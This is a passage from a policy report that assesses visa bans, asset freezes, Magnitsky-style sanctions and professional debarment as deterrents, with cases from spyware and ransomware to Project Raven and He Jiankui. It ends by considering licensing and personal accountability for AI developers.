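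A daughter barred because of her parent's conduct bears most of the penalty and, like someone barred for their nationality, cannot avoid it by behaving better. If she is estranged from her parent, the ban may not deter the parent either. Of the 496 people the State Department had publicly barred under section 7031(c) by December 2023, 226 were spouses or children of the accused, according to Human Rights First. Covering relatives makes more sense for a corrupt minister, who may spend stolen money through his family, than for a salaried engineer.

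### Targets who are never told

When the State Department imposed visa bans over violence in the West Bank in 2023, its spokesman said it would notify Israelis whose existing US visas it had revoked, but not the others. An Israeli spyware developer who normally travels without a visa might therefore learn of a ban only when trying to board a flight. The engineer in the example might find out earlier through the daughter, who holds a student visa.

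An undisclosed visa ban produces no specific deterrence, because people who don't know they have been penalized can't be deterred by fear of a second penalty. Banks, employers and other governments can't act on the ban either if they don't know about it. It incapacitates the target only by keeping them out of the United States, where they might have met investors or recruited staff.

General deterrence is still possible, because the policy is public even if the names are not. Several US officials told Human Rights First that withholding names can be useful because it can alarm a whole class of potential wrongdoers, especially in countries where many people have ties to the United States. One official believed that a visa policy announced in September 2023 had deterred interference in Liberia's elections that November. Withholding names makes some sense, because if the department had published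 the 13 names in April 2024, other people in the spyware trade would have known that they had not yet been banned.

These officials were judging their own policy, however, and activists in the countries concerned were more sceptical. A Nigerian activist saw no evidence that two rounds of bans on unnamed people had any significant effect. A Congolese group had not heard of the bans that the United States imposed on unnamed wildlife traffickers in 2021. When the State Department publicly barred three conservation officials for trafficking in 2023, local authorities opened an investigation, and the group was able to submit its own evidence. Just Security's *Shaming without Naming* reports that Ukraine's parliament passed a reform of a senior judge's court shortly after the department named and barred him for alleged corruption in December 2022. Ukrainian campaigners had demanded that reform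 for years, so the ban may have affected only its timing.

Secrecy also hides whether the government enforces a policy at all. Human Rights First counted 51 such announcements under President Biden, 26 of which did not indicate how many people they affected, if any. After officials announced the Khashoggi Ban, a Saudi prince who reportedly helped lure the journalist Jamal Khashoggi to his death visited the United States in 2021 and 2022. When two members of Congress asked why the department had not barred him, officials cited visa confidentiality.

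Figures for section 7031(c) suggest that some bans are easy to get around. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2022, officials found 31 visa applicants ineligible under that section. They also recorded 21 cases in which an applicant overcame such a finding, but did not explain how. The State Department gives people considering a job at a spyware vendor little reason to expect a ban, and even strict enforcement would not change that if nobody could see it. Congress could make enforcement visible by allowing the department to publish names, and members of both parties proposed a bill to do so in 2021.

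### The bans on European campaigners

Human Rights First warned in 2023 that officials could misuse the section, citing the first Trump administration's bans on staff of the International Criminal Court. On 28 May 2025 Rubio announced a policy against foreigners who "censor Americans". In *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans* (2025), he argued that foreign officials had taken "flagrant censorship actions" against US companies and residents without any authority. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces new visa restriction policy for foreign nationals who censor Americans* records two of his examples: threatening to arrest people for posts they made while on US soil, and demanding that American platforms adopt global moderation rules.

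In July the department revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several colleagues and family members. In early December the European Commission fined the social media platform X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules, and Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 23 December he announced the bans on the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four other Europeans. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), describes why the government chose each of them:

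- Breton had warned X's owner, Elon Musk, in a 2024 letter that the platform would face penalties if it did not curb illegal content.
- Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which documents hate and disinformation on platforms and presses advertisers to respond.
- Clare Melford leads the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation.
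- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg work for HateAid, a German charity that helps victims of online abuse to get posts removed and to seek legal redress.

Rubio's complaint about foreign officials has some merit where a foreign government penalises speech by people in the United States. But four of the five people banned had no power to fine or arrest anyone, and the fifth, Breton, had left office. European politicians and technology watchdogs called the bans "an act of repression", according to ABA Journal's *Europe condemns U.S. move to bar individuals over tech monitoring*.

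These bans also provide some of the clearest evidence that the power can deter. The plaintiff in the court case is a coalition of about 500 researchers and organisations in 47 countries. After the bans, members asked the coalition to remove their names from its website, refused to be named in its reports and stopped speaking publicly. Some living in the United States had already skipped its 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared being refused re-entry. The evidence comes from the coalition and its members, who had a reason to emphasise the harm, but the judge found it strong enough to let the case proceed.

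The conditions were unusually favourable to deterrence. Officials named the targets, warned others to "reverse course" and said they were ready to extend the list. Many of the researchers also lived in the United States or needed to travel there. Ahmed, a permanent resident with an American wife and child, faced deportation until another court blocked his detention. Few spyware executives have as much to lose in the United States. The same power may therefore frighten researchers who study harmful technology more than the people who sell it.

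On 14 July 2026 the court suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment by penalising people for their viewpoint. The suspension covers all visa applicants and holders who do this kind of work, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen (2026). The court's reasoning concerns protected speech, so it is of little help to someone barred for selling phone-hacking software or running a scam.

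The spyware and cybercrime policies still rest on the same broad section of the law, and outsiders have even less chance to check how officials apply them. Betsy Cooper of the Aspen Policy Academy, which trains people to work on public policy, told CyberScoop that she supported the cybercrime bans as long as the government used them only against verified scammers. Nobody outside the government can check this without the 32 names.

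## Asset freezes and Magnitsky-style sanctions

An asset freeze blocks a listed person's property and forbids others to do business with them. Because almost everyone needs a bank, a freeze matters even to people who don't want to travel and so wouldn't be affected by a visa ban. Magnitsky-style sanctions combine a freeze with a travel ban to punish human rights abuse or corruption anywhere in the world. They are named after Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian tax adviser who died in a Moscow jail in 2009 after accusing officials of a huge tax fraud.

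### From the listing to the petition

If the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put the spyware engineer from the earlier examples on its sanctions list, it would give no warning, because the engineer could use the time to move money out of reach.

Every American bank or broker that holds the engineer's money must now block it and report it to OFAC. The engineer still owns the money but cannot withdraw it. Americans and American companies may not hire the engineer, sell them software or process their card payments without a licence. OFAC can fine a company that breaks these rules by mistake.

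Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, the freeze also covers any firm at least half owned by listed people. OFAC adds together the stakes of all listed people, even those it listed under different programmes. If the vendor's founder owns 30 per cent and the engineer 20 per cent, listing both freezes the vendor's assets even if OFAC never names the vendor, but listing only one of them does not.

The founder could try to escape the rule by selling a few shares to a cousin. In guidance of 31 March 2026, OFAC said it would disregard sham transfers and listed warning signs, such as a sale to a relative or a sale shortly before the seller is sanctioned. The law firm Davis Polk argues that this blurs a clear test, because control over a firm may now count as well as ownership. It adds that OFAC does not explain how a bank can confirm that a suspicious sale is genuine. The bank's easiest response is to refuse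 the customer.

Banks outside the United States often refuse to serve listed people too. A Greek bank does not have to obey OFAC when it handles euros for a customer in Athens. But it needs American banks to make dollar payments, and OFAC can list anyone who gives a listed person material support. Closing one engineer's account costs the bank very little, while losing access to dollars could ruin it. For a listed person who keeps no money in the United States, most of the harm comes from these refusals.

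The engineer can petition OFAC for removal from the sanctions list and propose remedies, such as resigning from a sanctioned company, which gives them a reason to leave the vendor. But OFAC has no deadline for its decision, the money stays frozen in the meantime, and American courts rarely overrule the agency on national security.

### Who has something to lose

In September 2025 the British defence think tank RUSI brought together officials, researchers and industry experts to assess sanctions on hackers. They thought asset freezes were unlikely to deter foreign intelligence officers, and noted that some Russian operatives win praise at home after being sanctioned. Cryptocurrency exchanges, data brokers and other businesses that serve hackers are more vulnerable because they need financial services and international customers. Criminal groups are even more vulnerable because their partners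 may stop working with them.

The participants also saw differences between countries. Sanctions have cut some Iranian hackers off from Western technology and finance. North Korean hackers still steal cryptocurrency but have more trouble turning it into usable money. Sanctioning individual Chinese hackers has had little direct effect. These are the unattributed opinions of people who work on sanctions, some of whom helped impose them, and governments publish little data on the assets they freeze.

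A spyware vendor resembles the commercial suppliers more than the intelligence officers. It buys exploits abroad, invoices foreign ministries and needs banks for both.

China's sanctions on Americans show how much the effect of a listing depends on the country that imposes it. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets the foreign ministry freeze a listed person's property in China, restrict their travel and forbid business with them. *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, counts two targets added in 2022, seven in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 39 in 2025, most of them American defence companies. In December 2025 the ministry listed Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which builds AI-guided drones, and he called the listing a "Christmas gift".

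WilmerHale expects Chinese listings to be largely symbolic because few of the people named have property in China, but it thinks they could affect executives with ties there, especially Chinese-Americans. American listings frighten more people because far more people need dollars than need a Chinese bank account.

### The legal bases

The government's choice of law depends on the kind of harm.

| Legal basis | Year | Conduct that can lead to a listing |
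|---|---|---|
| US Global Magnitsky Act and Executive Order 13818 | 2016 and 2017 | Serious human rights abuse or corruption |
| US Executive Order 13694, as amended | 2015 | Cyber operations from abroad that significantly threaten US security, foreign policy or the economy |
| US Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | 2023 | Significant theft of American trade secrets |
| EU cyber regime | 2019 | Cyber-attacks with a significant effect on the EU or its members |
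| EU human rights regime | 2020 | Abuses such as torture and arbitrary detention, and widespread or systematic violations of other rights |
| UK human rights regulations | 2020 | Violations of the right to life and of freedom from torture and slavery |
| UK cyber regulations | 2020 | Cyber activity that undermines the security or prosperity of the UK or another country |

Executive Order 13818 is broader than the Global Magnitsky Act, which it implements. Congress wrote the Act to protect people who expose official wrongdoing or defend human rights, while the order covers "serious human rights abuse" against anyone. The Treasury has used the order against Chinese officials over the repression in Xinjiang.

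President Obama issued the cyber order in 2015 and extended it to election interference in 2016. President Trump limited it to foreign persons in 2025. The Treasury used the cyber order, rather than the Magnitsky order, against the Intellexa executives.

A US intellectual property law requires the President to penalise foreigners who knowingly steal American trade secrets, or benefit from the theft, when the theft poses a significant threat to the United States. The US government has used it against Operation Zero, a Russian broker of software exploits. A foreigner who stole an American AI company's unpublished model weights could fall under the same law.

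The three rights protected by the British human rights regulations do not include privacy, so a company that helps police read a journalist's messages is hard to list unless the surveillance contributes to a killing or torture. The EU's human rights regime can cover violations of free expression, but all 27 governments must agree to each listing. They must also agree on cyber listings, and they are often reluctant to share the intelligence that would persuade the others. RUSI counted only 17 people and four organisations on the EU's cyber list, six years after the EU created it.

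### Success rates

The most systematic evidence on targeted sanctions comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than forty scholars and practitioners. Nobody had comprehensively studied the effects of UN sanctions in their first twenty years (Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho, *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions*, 2012). The Consortium judged coercion, constraint and signalling separately. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that sanctions meant to coerce a change in behaviour worked 10 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those meant to constrain or signal.

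These rates are hard to apply to a spyware engineer. The UN's targets were mostly governments, armed groups and terrorists, who are often willing to suffer a great deal for their cause, whereas a salaried engineer can change jobs. On the other hand, UN sanctions, unlike a single government's listing, bind every member state. The UN also rarely uses sanctions alone, so the Consortium could not fully separate their effect from that of peacekeepers or negotiations.

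The 10 per cent figure may also understate the value of threatening sanctions. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them. When a threat succeeds, the government does not need to impose sanctions, so a study of imposed sanctions misses the case. For the same reason, the figures leave out engineers who turned down a job after reading that someone else had been sanctioned.

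Sanctions also seem more likely to work early on. In data on sanctions against whole countries, about 40 per cent of the successes came in the first year, because targets adjust to their losses. An engineer who has already moved their savings and found a bank willing to serve them also has less reason to give in.

*How Targeted Sanctions Can Make Human Rights Worse* used the Consortium's data on Africa between 1992 and 2008 to examine whether penalising leaders spares their population, and concluded that such sanctions can also worsen human rights. This is a reason for caution about listing ministers, who control police forces, but it is less relevant to vendors, who do not.

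Evidence on Global Magnitsky listings is thinner. Human Rights First's *Global Magnitsky Sanctions* page has public trackers of who the US government has listed and delisted, which measure how much it uses the power but not what the sanctions achieve. Massaro (2026), in *Corruption Sanctions Have Their Flaws. Impose Them Anyway*, concedes that corruption sanctions may not break up networks or force anyone to change, but defends them because they protect US systems and strengthen reform efforts abroad. By his standard, keeping a vendor's profits out of American banks would count as a success even if the vendor kept operating.

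The Sentry, which investigates corruption and conflict in Africa, interviewed experts on how to improve sanctions. All of them thought that listing a whole network works better than listing individuals without their supporters. This is expert opinion about armed conflicts, not a measured effect, but the reasoning also applies to spyware, because a vendor keeps its shell companies, investors and banks if OFAC lists only one of its engineers.

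### Ransomware groups

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Sanctions on the criminals behind it also bind the victims, because an American company that pays a listed hacker breaks the law. Listing a gang's leader can therefore cut the gang's income even if he has never owned anything outside Russia.

According to *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce*, by MacColl, Mott and Saiz Erausquin, the British government also wants to expose the criminals' identities and make other criminals distrust the services they sell. Gangs often lease their software to affiliates, who carry out attacks and share the ransom, and an affiliate has little reason to work with a gang that victims are forbidden to pay.

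Evil Corp, a Russian group that stole more than $100 million from financial institutions in 40 countries, is one of the longer-running tests of sanctions on individuals. In December 2019 the US indicted and sanctioned its head, Maksim Yakubets, and an administrator, Igor Turashev, and sanctioned several other members. Silicon Republic's *Evil Corp cybercriminals targeted with UK sanctions* reports that Britain's National Crime Agency believes the group's influence started to dwindle towards the end of 2019. An agency director said Evil Corp had changed its tactics since the sanctions and had less capacity to operate, according to Information Security Buzz.

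Some members of Evil Corp continued to commit crimes. ITPro's *UK's NCA sanctions members of the 'Evil Corp' gang* reports that Britain sanctioned 16 people in 2024, seven of whom investigators had not previously identified. One of the seven, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, had also worked as an affiliate of LockBit, a rival ransomware service. He may have moved there because victims could still pay LockBit.

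It is hard to say how much of Evil Corp's decline the sanctions caused. The indictments came at the same time, the agency was assessing a campaign it had taken part in, and nobody knows how the group would have fared without the sanctions.

The effect of sanctions on LockBit is also hard to isolate. In February 2024 police from several countries seized its servers, and in May the US, Britain and Australia sanctioned its leader, Dmitry Khoroshev. RUSI's experts thought that exposure and coordinated disruption damaged LockBit's credibility and split its network of partners, but they didn't separate out the contribution of the sanctions. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, compares the action against LockBit with those against three other criminal operations and warns against equating publicity with impact.

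Gangs, like spyware firms, can return under another name. Former American officials at the RUSI meeting therefore favoured naming the members as well as the gang, because members keep their identities and contacts and investigators can follow them.

### Listing ordinary staff

Most personal sanctions target leaders, but Britain and the EU have begun to sanction ordinary employees of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that spreads disinformation for the Kremlin. Its staff clone the websites of Western newspapers and fill them with invented stories, in a campaign known as Doppelgänger. According to the UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026), the organisations behind such networks flood social media with counterfeit documents and deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio and video).

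The EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023. In October 2024 Britain sanctioned the agency and three of its leaders, including Andrey Perla, whom the UK government's *UK sanctions Putin’s interference actors* describes as a project director. The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, reports that Perla kept working after the sanctions and was among those coordinating disinformation in Armenia before its June 2026 election.

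In May 2026 Britain listed 49 more employees, including writers, translators and video makers. On 16 November the EU listed 24, 22 of whom Britain had already listed. The 24 include caricaturists, a system administrator and Perla, whom the EU calls the agency's "chief ideologue" (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*). The EU says it listed them because they helped to develop and run the agency's campaigns against Europe and Ukraine (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group*).

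There is a good economic argument for listing junior staff. A translator may earn only slightly more at the agency than at an ordinary publisher. If the difference is $2,000 a year and a listing would cost the translator $50,000 in lost foreign clients and travel, a 5 per cent chance of being listed makes the job a bad choice financially. Deterring the spyware engineer took a 7.5 per cent chance of losing $2 million.

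The argument against sanctioning junior staff is that they are easy to replace. A language model can now write much of what a social media commenter writes, so the agency might not need to replace the commenter. A translator who has no foreign clients and never expected to leave Russia would also lose far less than $50,000.

Governments can rarely identify such people without a leak. The Insider obtained hacked internal documents and correspondence, and says the EU's listing followed its investigations. Its reporting cannot fully explain the listing, since Britain had named most of the 24 six months earlier. But a clerk who doubts that such a leak will happen again has little reason to fear sanctions.

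It is too early to know whether sanctioning staff works. Resignations or trouble in hiring would be useful evidence, but the British government mentions neither in its account of its action. It does say that two propaganda websites, Euromore and Golos, stopped regular operations after Britain sanctioned them in December 2025. By May 2026 Britain was sanctioning two new sites that it said had been set up to continue their work.

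### Mistakes and the right to be heard

The British foreign ministry's *Sanctions Notice* (FCDO, 2026) lists several people for "working as a social media commenter" at the agency. To list someone, the minister needs only "reasonable grounds to suspect" involvement. Some entries give a name, a gender and Russian nationality but no date of birth, so a bank checking customers against the list could easily confuse a commenter with someone else of the same name.

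Sanctions screening sometimes flags the wrong people. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because a credit report wrongly suggested that he was on OFAC's sanctions list. The credit agency, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. The resulting class action covered more than 8,000 people who had been wrongly flagged.

People get no hearing before they are put on a sanctions list. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Corruption sanctions* explains that governments adopted sanctions that need no conviction because corrupt people often enjoy impunity at home. *Crime and Sanctions* points out that the laws are broad enough to let governments impose hardship on people they would have liked to prosecute. Ransomware suspects in Russia are among these people, and without a listing they would usually face no penalty.

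The objection is stronger where the conduct is speech. In December 2025 the EU listed several commentators for spreading Russian disinformation, including the Swiss former intelligence officer Jacques Baud. Ninon Colneric, a former judge at the EU's Court of Justice, and the law professor Alina Miron concluded in a legal opinion for Members of the European Parliament that the regime breaches EU law because it is disproportionate and unclear and offers no hearing before a listing, as Brussels Signal's *European geopolitical analysts sanctioned for claiming Ukraine and NATO triggered Russian reaction* (2025) reports. An *Open Letter on EU Sanctions and Fundamental Rights* asks the EU to suspend all listings of individuals until courts have examined them, and to limit future listings to conduct that a state has demonstrably directed. The Social Design Agency's staff would probably meet that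 test, but an independent commentator might not.

In a January 2026 reply to members of the European Parliament, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, argued that a warning would let people move their assets, that the Council regularly reviews its listings and that anyone listed can ask independent EU courts to annul the decision (Kallas, 2026). The first point is a convincing reason to freeze assets without warning, but it does not explain why a hearing should not follow within days. Kallas also maintains that a freeze leaves property rights unaffected because the EU does not confiscate anything, which is hard to accept when the person can't use their bank account. In 2008 the EU's highest court held that freezing the assets of the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi without a hearing was an unjustified restriction of his right to property.

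Kadi's case also shows how slowly review can work. The UN listed him in 2001 over alleged links to terrorism and removed him in 2012. The next year the EU court found that nobody had produced evidence to support the allegations.

### The listing of Alexandre de Moraes

On 30 July 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, under the Magnitsky order. The State Department had already revoked his visa. The Treasury accused him of ordering arbitrary detentions and suppressing free speech. De Moraes was overseeing the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro, an ally of President Trump, for plotting a coup. In September the court convicted Bolsonaro, and the Treasury then sanctioned de Moraes's wife.

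The administration's defenders could point to real grievances, since de Moraes had ordered American platforms to close accounts and critics in Brazil considered some of his detentions excessive. But Bill Browder, the investor who had employed Magnitsky and later led the campaign for Magnitsky laws, said that de Moraes fitted neither of the law's categories.

The listing put Brazilian banks in a difficult position because they need dollars but must obey Brazilian courts. In August another Supreme Court judge, Flávio Dino, ruled that foreign government orders have no automatic effect in Brazil, and bank shares fell.

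The Treasury removed de Moraes and his wife from the list on 12 December 2025. The administration said that keeping him on it no longer served US foreign policy, and officials had welcomed a Brazilian bill that would shorten Bolsonaro's sentence. De Moraes had not reversed his decisions, so even if the sanctions helped Washington bargain with Brazil, they did not deter him.

Other uses of the sanctions power have raised similar complaints. *What has changed is who the U.S. consider to be friends* (Cruvellier, 2026) describes US sanctions as a threat to the existence of the International Criminal Court. Legal 500's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the US delisted the Venezuelan politician Jorge Rodríguez during diplomatic negotiations. In April 2026, Human Rights First, which campaigns for Magnitsky sanctions, published a post titled *Dubious Delistings and the Misuse of Targeted Sanctions*.

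Political listings, like mistaken ones, weaken the deterrent for everyone else. The engineer turns down the vendor's job when it carries a 10 per cent chance of a listing. But suppose that people who stay out of the trade also run a 3 per cent chance of a listing, for political reasons they can't control. Taking the job then adds only seven percentage points of risk, an expected loss of $140,000. That is less than the extra pay, so the engineer accepts.

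Political delistings also weaken the deterrent, because a target can hope that a deal between governments will end the listing. If the engineer expects a listing to end early and cost $1 million instead of $2 million, the chance of listing needed to deter them doubles to 15 per cent. Moiseienko (2026), in *The U.S. Government Must Preserve the Soft Power of Its Sanctions*, argues that sanctions will remain effective only if governments apply them clearly, consistently and credibly. A listing gives an engineer reason to leave the vendor only if leaving is a more reliable way off the list than having political connections.

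## Debarment and other professional bans

Debarment excludes a person or firm from government contracts, licences or a regulated activity, for a set time or for life. It is narrower than an asset freeze, which cuts a person off from almost everyone who might pay them, lend to them or sell to them. Because debarment does not freeze their savings, it hurts only people who need to work in the field they are barred from.

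Several other penalties resemble debarment but are narrower. If the spyware engineer from the earlier examples moves to an ordinary software company that then finds out about the old job, the company can dismiss the engineer, who can start at a competitor the next week. If the work requires a licence, the licensing body can withdraw it, but only from someone who holds one, whereas a government can debar a person who never did. A British court can disqualify the spyware vendor's founder from running companies for between two and 15 years, but the founder may still write code as an employee during that time. A professional society can expel a member, who can keep working unless the law makes membership compulsory, as it does for lawyers in many countries.

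### Contracts and export licences

The US government debars contractors under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its rulebook for buying goods and services. An agency official sends the person or firm a notice explaining why they may be debarred, considers the reply and decides. A conviction for fraud or bribery is enough to debar them. Without a conviction, the official usually needs evidence that the misconduct more likely than not happened. Federal agencies then refuse the debarred party new contracts, usually for up to three years. The official can also extend a company's ban to managers who knew about the misconduct.

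The regulation allows agencies to debar someone only to protect the government as a buyer, not as a punishment. A firm that has removed the culprits and changed its procedures therefore has a good case for keeping its contracts. Debarment is officially meant to incapacitate, and any deterrence is a by-product. It could badly hurt an AI company with large federal contracts, but not a spyware vendor that sells only to foreign interior ministries.

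Arms-export debarment matters more to people who build hacking tools. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), Americans need the State Department's approval to export weapons or to provide "defense services", which include helping foreigners build certain intelligence equipment. The department can debar people after a criminal conviction, which is called statutory debarment. According to its *Administrative Debarment under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), an assistant secretary can also impose administrative debarment without a conviction, after the department's own proceedings establish a violation.

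Both kinds typically last three years, but neither ends automatically. According to the U.S. State Department (2022), people under statutory debarment remain barred until it approves a request for reinstatement. The department also will not consider any licence application involving a debarred person, so a defence firm that hires one puts its own exports at risk. A later U.S. State Department notice gives each person's court, case number, conviction date and month of birth, which makes mistaken identity much less likely than with Britain's list of social media commenters.

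### Project Raven

Project Raven was a hacking operation for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), staffed partly by former American intelligence operatives. Reuters exposed it in 2019. Its targets included dissidents, journalists, politicians and American companies.

Ryan Adams, Marc Baier and Daniel Gericke had worked for CyberPoint, an American company that served the UAE government with the State Department's approval. In late 2015 and early 2016 the UAE moved its contracts to an Emirati competitor, DarkMatter, which hired several of CyberPoint's American managers, including these three. They worked there between January 2016 and November 2019 and built "zero-click" systems, which break into a device without its owner opening a link or file. The State Department says the systems gave their users access to tens of millions of devices. Its case was based on the men's lack of a licence to provide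 such services for DarkMatter.

In September 2021 they reached a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the defendants keep to the terms. The men admitted their conduct, gave up their security clearances and agreed to pay a combined $1.7 million, CyberScoop reports. None of them went to prison, but the agreement barred them from holding a US clearance again and restricted the jobs they could take, including work on breaking into computer networks.

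Split equally, the $1.7 million comes to about $570,000 each for nearly four years at DarkMatter. Over the same period, the engineer in the running example would earn about $585,000 more at the spyware vendor than elsewhere. The engineer would roughly break even if certain to face such a payment, and would come out ahead on average with any chance of avoiding it. For someone whose career was in American intelligence, losing a clearance for life was probably the heavier penalty.

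The debarment came in August 2022. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Department of State Concludes Settlements of Alleged Export Violations* (2022) presents the case as part of its efforts to stop offensive hacking capabilities from spreading. The three men could not apply for reinstatement until the summer of 2025, and then had to show that they had corrected the problems behind the violations. The debarment added little at first, because the men had already accepted limits on their work. The penalties also did not shut them out of the technology industry. Gericke was a senior executive at ExpressVPN, a privacy software company, which kept him on and said it had known the main facts of his past when it hired him.

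The official findings also helped Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights campaigner who has a lawsuit in Oregon against DarkMatter and the three men over the alleged hacking of her phone. Her lawyers filed the U.S. State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) to Baier as an exhibit.

To penalise the three under export law, officials had to show that their systems counted as defence services. In 2022 Congress passed a restriction that depends instead on who the employer is. For 30 months after leaving certain intelligence posts, people may not do security, intelligence or military work for a foreign government, or for a company that such a government largely controls or finances. For a few governments, including those of China and Russia, the ban is permanent. A deliberate violation carries up to five years in prison. This rule is easier to obey than the export rules, because a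 former officer can usually tell from a job offer whether it applies.

There is little evidence that the case deterred others. An executive at the defence contractor L3Harris began selling exploits to a Russian broker in 2022, soon after the settlement. One such case can't show how many people turned down similar offers, and those who did may have been responding to the new law. The risk of punishment was also modest. Reuters counted more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives in Project Raven, and prosecutors made public agreements with three, at most one in four, after journalists had exposed the operation.

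### He Jiankui

The best-known professional ban on a scientist followed the birth of the first gene-edited babies, which the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced in November 2018. He had edited their DNA as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Prosecutors showed that his team had fabricated an ethics certificate.

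He Jiankui was charged with illegal medical practice because neither he nor his two co-defendants were qualified as doctors. China later amended its Criminal Law to forbid implanting edited embryos (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). Before that specific crime existed, medical licensing rules allowed prosecutors to charge someone outside the profession.

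Zhang's *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice* (2019) reports that the authorities also banned those involved for life from working in assisted reproduction and from applying for research funding or human genetic material. The ban did not stop Hong Kong, another part of China, from giving He Jiankui a visa under a scheme for top talent in February 2023, after his release. Officials then admitted that they had not asked applicants about criminal records and revoked the visa the same day, Fortune (2023) reports. The Standard's *Controversial scientist's HK visa revoked due to false statements* adds that the immigration department suspected him of making false statements, opened a criminal investigation and began requiring applicants to declare any convictions.

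The lifetime ban also left room for gene editing unrelated to reproduction. By June 2023, He Jiankui said he had set up a laboratory in Beijing, with five staff and money from two American donors, to develop a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. NPR's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023) reports that the authorities had published few details of the limits on his work. In March 2023, 18 Chinese experts had called for his ban to be widened to experiments on people, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ban He Jiankui, creator of gene-edited babies, from experimenting on people*.

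His comeback may have been smaller than it looked. In a later interview, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, he admitted that he had no laboratory in Beijing, although he had posted photos suggesting he did. He also had no academic post, and said the government had taken his passport. If that is true, the penalties largely incapacitated him without changing his mind. NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025) describes how he has gone from repentant to defiant since his release.

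The effect on other scientists is harder to judge. Stanford law professor Henry Greely told the Financial Times that hundreds or thousands of scientists could have done the same experiment, given the money and the "stupidity" (Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026)). In August 2025, nearly seven years after the announcement, NPR described American start-ups that planned to edit embryos, but none that had produced a baby. That is consistent with general deterrence, but also with other explanations, since no country permitted the procedure and scientists condemned it almost unanimously. Some entrepreneurs hope to change the rules, and others talk of moving to Próspera, a lightly regulated city in Honduras.

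A recent case in Shanghai suggests that his punishment did not deter related misconduct. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl died after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment for which her parents had paid $860,000. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Jane Qiu, 2026) reports that the consent form did not mention the risk of death and that the researchers left her death out of their paper in *Nature*. The hospital paid a modest fine. According to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026), the lead scientist lost his job only after *Science* magazine had exposed the death and the government had investigated. He was fired about 20 months after she died. Nagin's work on certainty would predict that even a famous prison sentence does little to deter misconduct when hospitals can conceal deaths.

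### Why AI engineers have no licence to lose

These penalties relied on existing export licences, security clearances and medical qualifications. AI engineers generally need none of these. Anyone with enough computing power can train or adapt a model, so a government that wants to bar a reckless developer from the field has no licence to withdraw and cannot charge the developer with practising without one.

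A licence would give the spyware engineer more to lose. Suppose the engineer could earn $250,000 a year with a licence and $100,000 without one. Losing it for three years would cost $450,000, so an extra $150,000 from one year at the vendor would be worth the risk unless the chance of losing the licence was above 33 per cent. Losing it for the remaining 20 years of a career would cost $3 million, and the threshold would fall to 5 per cent. But if the vendor keeps paying the engineer and operates in a country that ignores the licence, the engineer loses nothing until they want a lawful job at home.

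Most proposals would license companies rather than people. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Withdrawing it would stop a company from doing such development, but its managers could join another company.

The US precedent for licensing individual software engineers is discouraging. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had already opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, partly because it doubted that a licence would make software more reliable. Even in established branches of engineering, most US states exempt people from licensing if they design products for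 their own employer, as most developers of large AI models do.

Licensing every AI engineer would also burden students and small firms far more than the companies with the most powerful models. Someone would have to decide what counts as misconduct. Packin and Jabotinsky distinguish blacklisting people for breaking the law from blacklisting them on moral grounds, and AI has few agreed professional standards that could keep a licensing board from doing the second. The officials who used visa bans against researchers of online hate could use a licensing board in the same way.

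Personal duties for a few senior managers look more practical. Under Britain's regime for bankers, regulators approve the most senior managers, and banks must certify each year that other staff in sensitive jobs are fit to do them. If a bank breaks the rules, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators can also ban people from the industry. An AI company under such a regime would have to name in advance the person responsible for each model's release. That would make it much easier to identify a responsible individual among hundreds of contributors, even if AI agents had done most of the work.

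An early version of SB 1047, a California bill, included a much weaker personal duty. It required developers of the most expensive models to certify compliance with safety rules under penalty of perjury. Some investors warned that founders could go to prison, although perjury requires a deliberate falsehood. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

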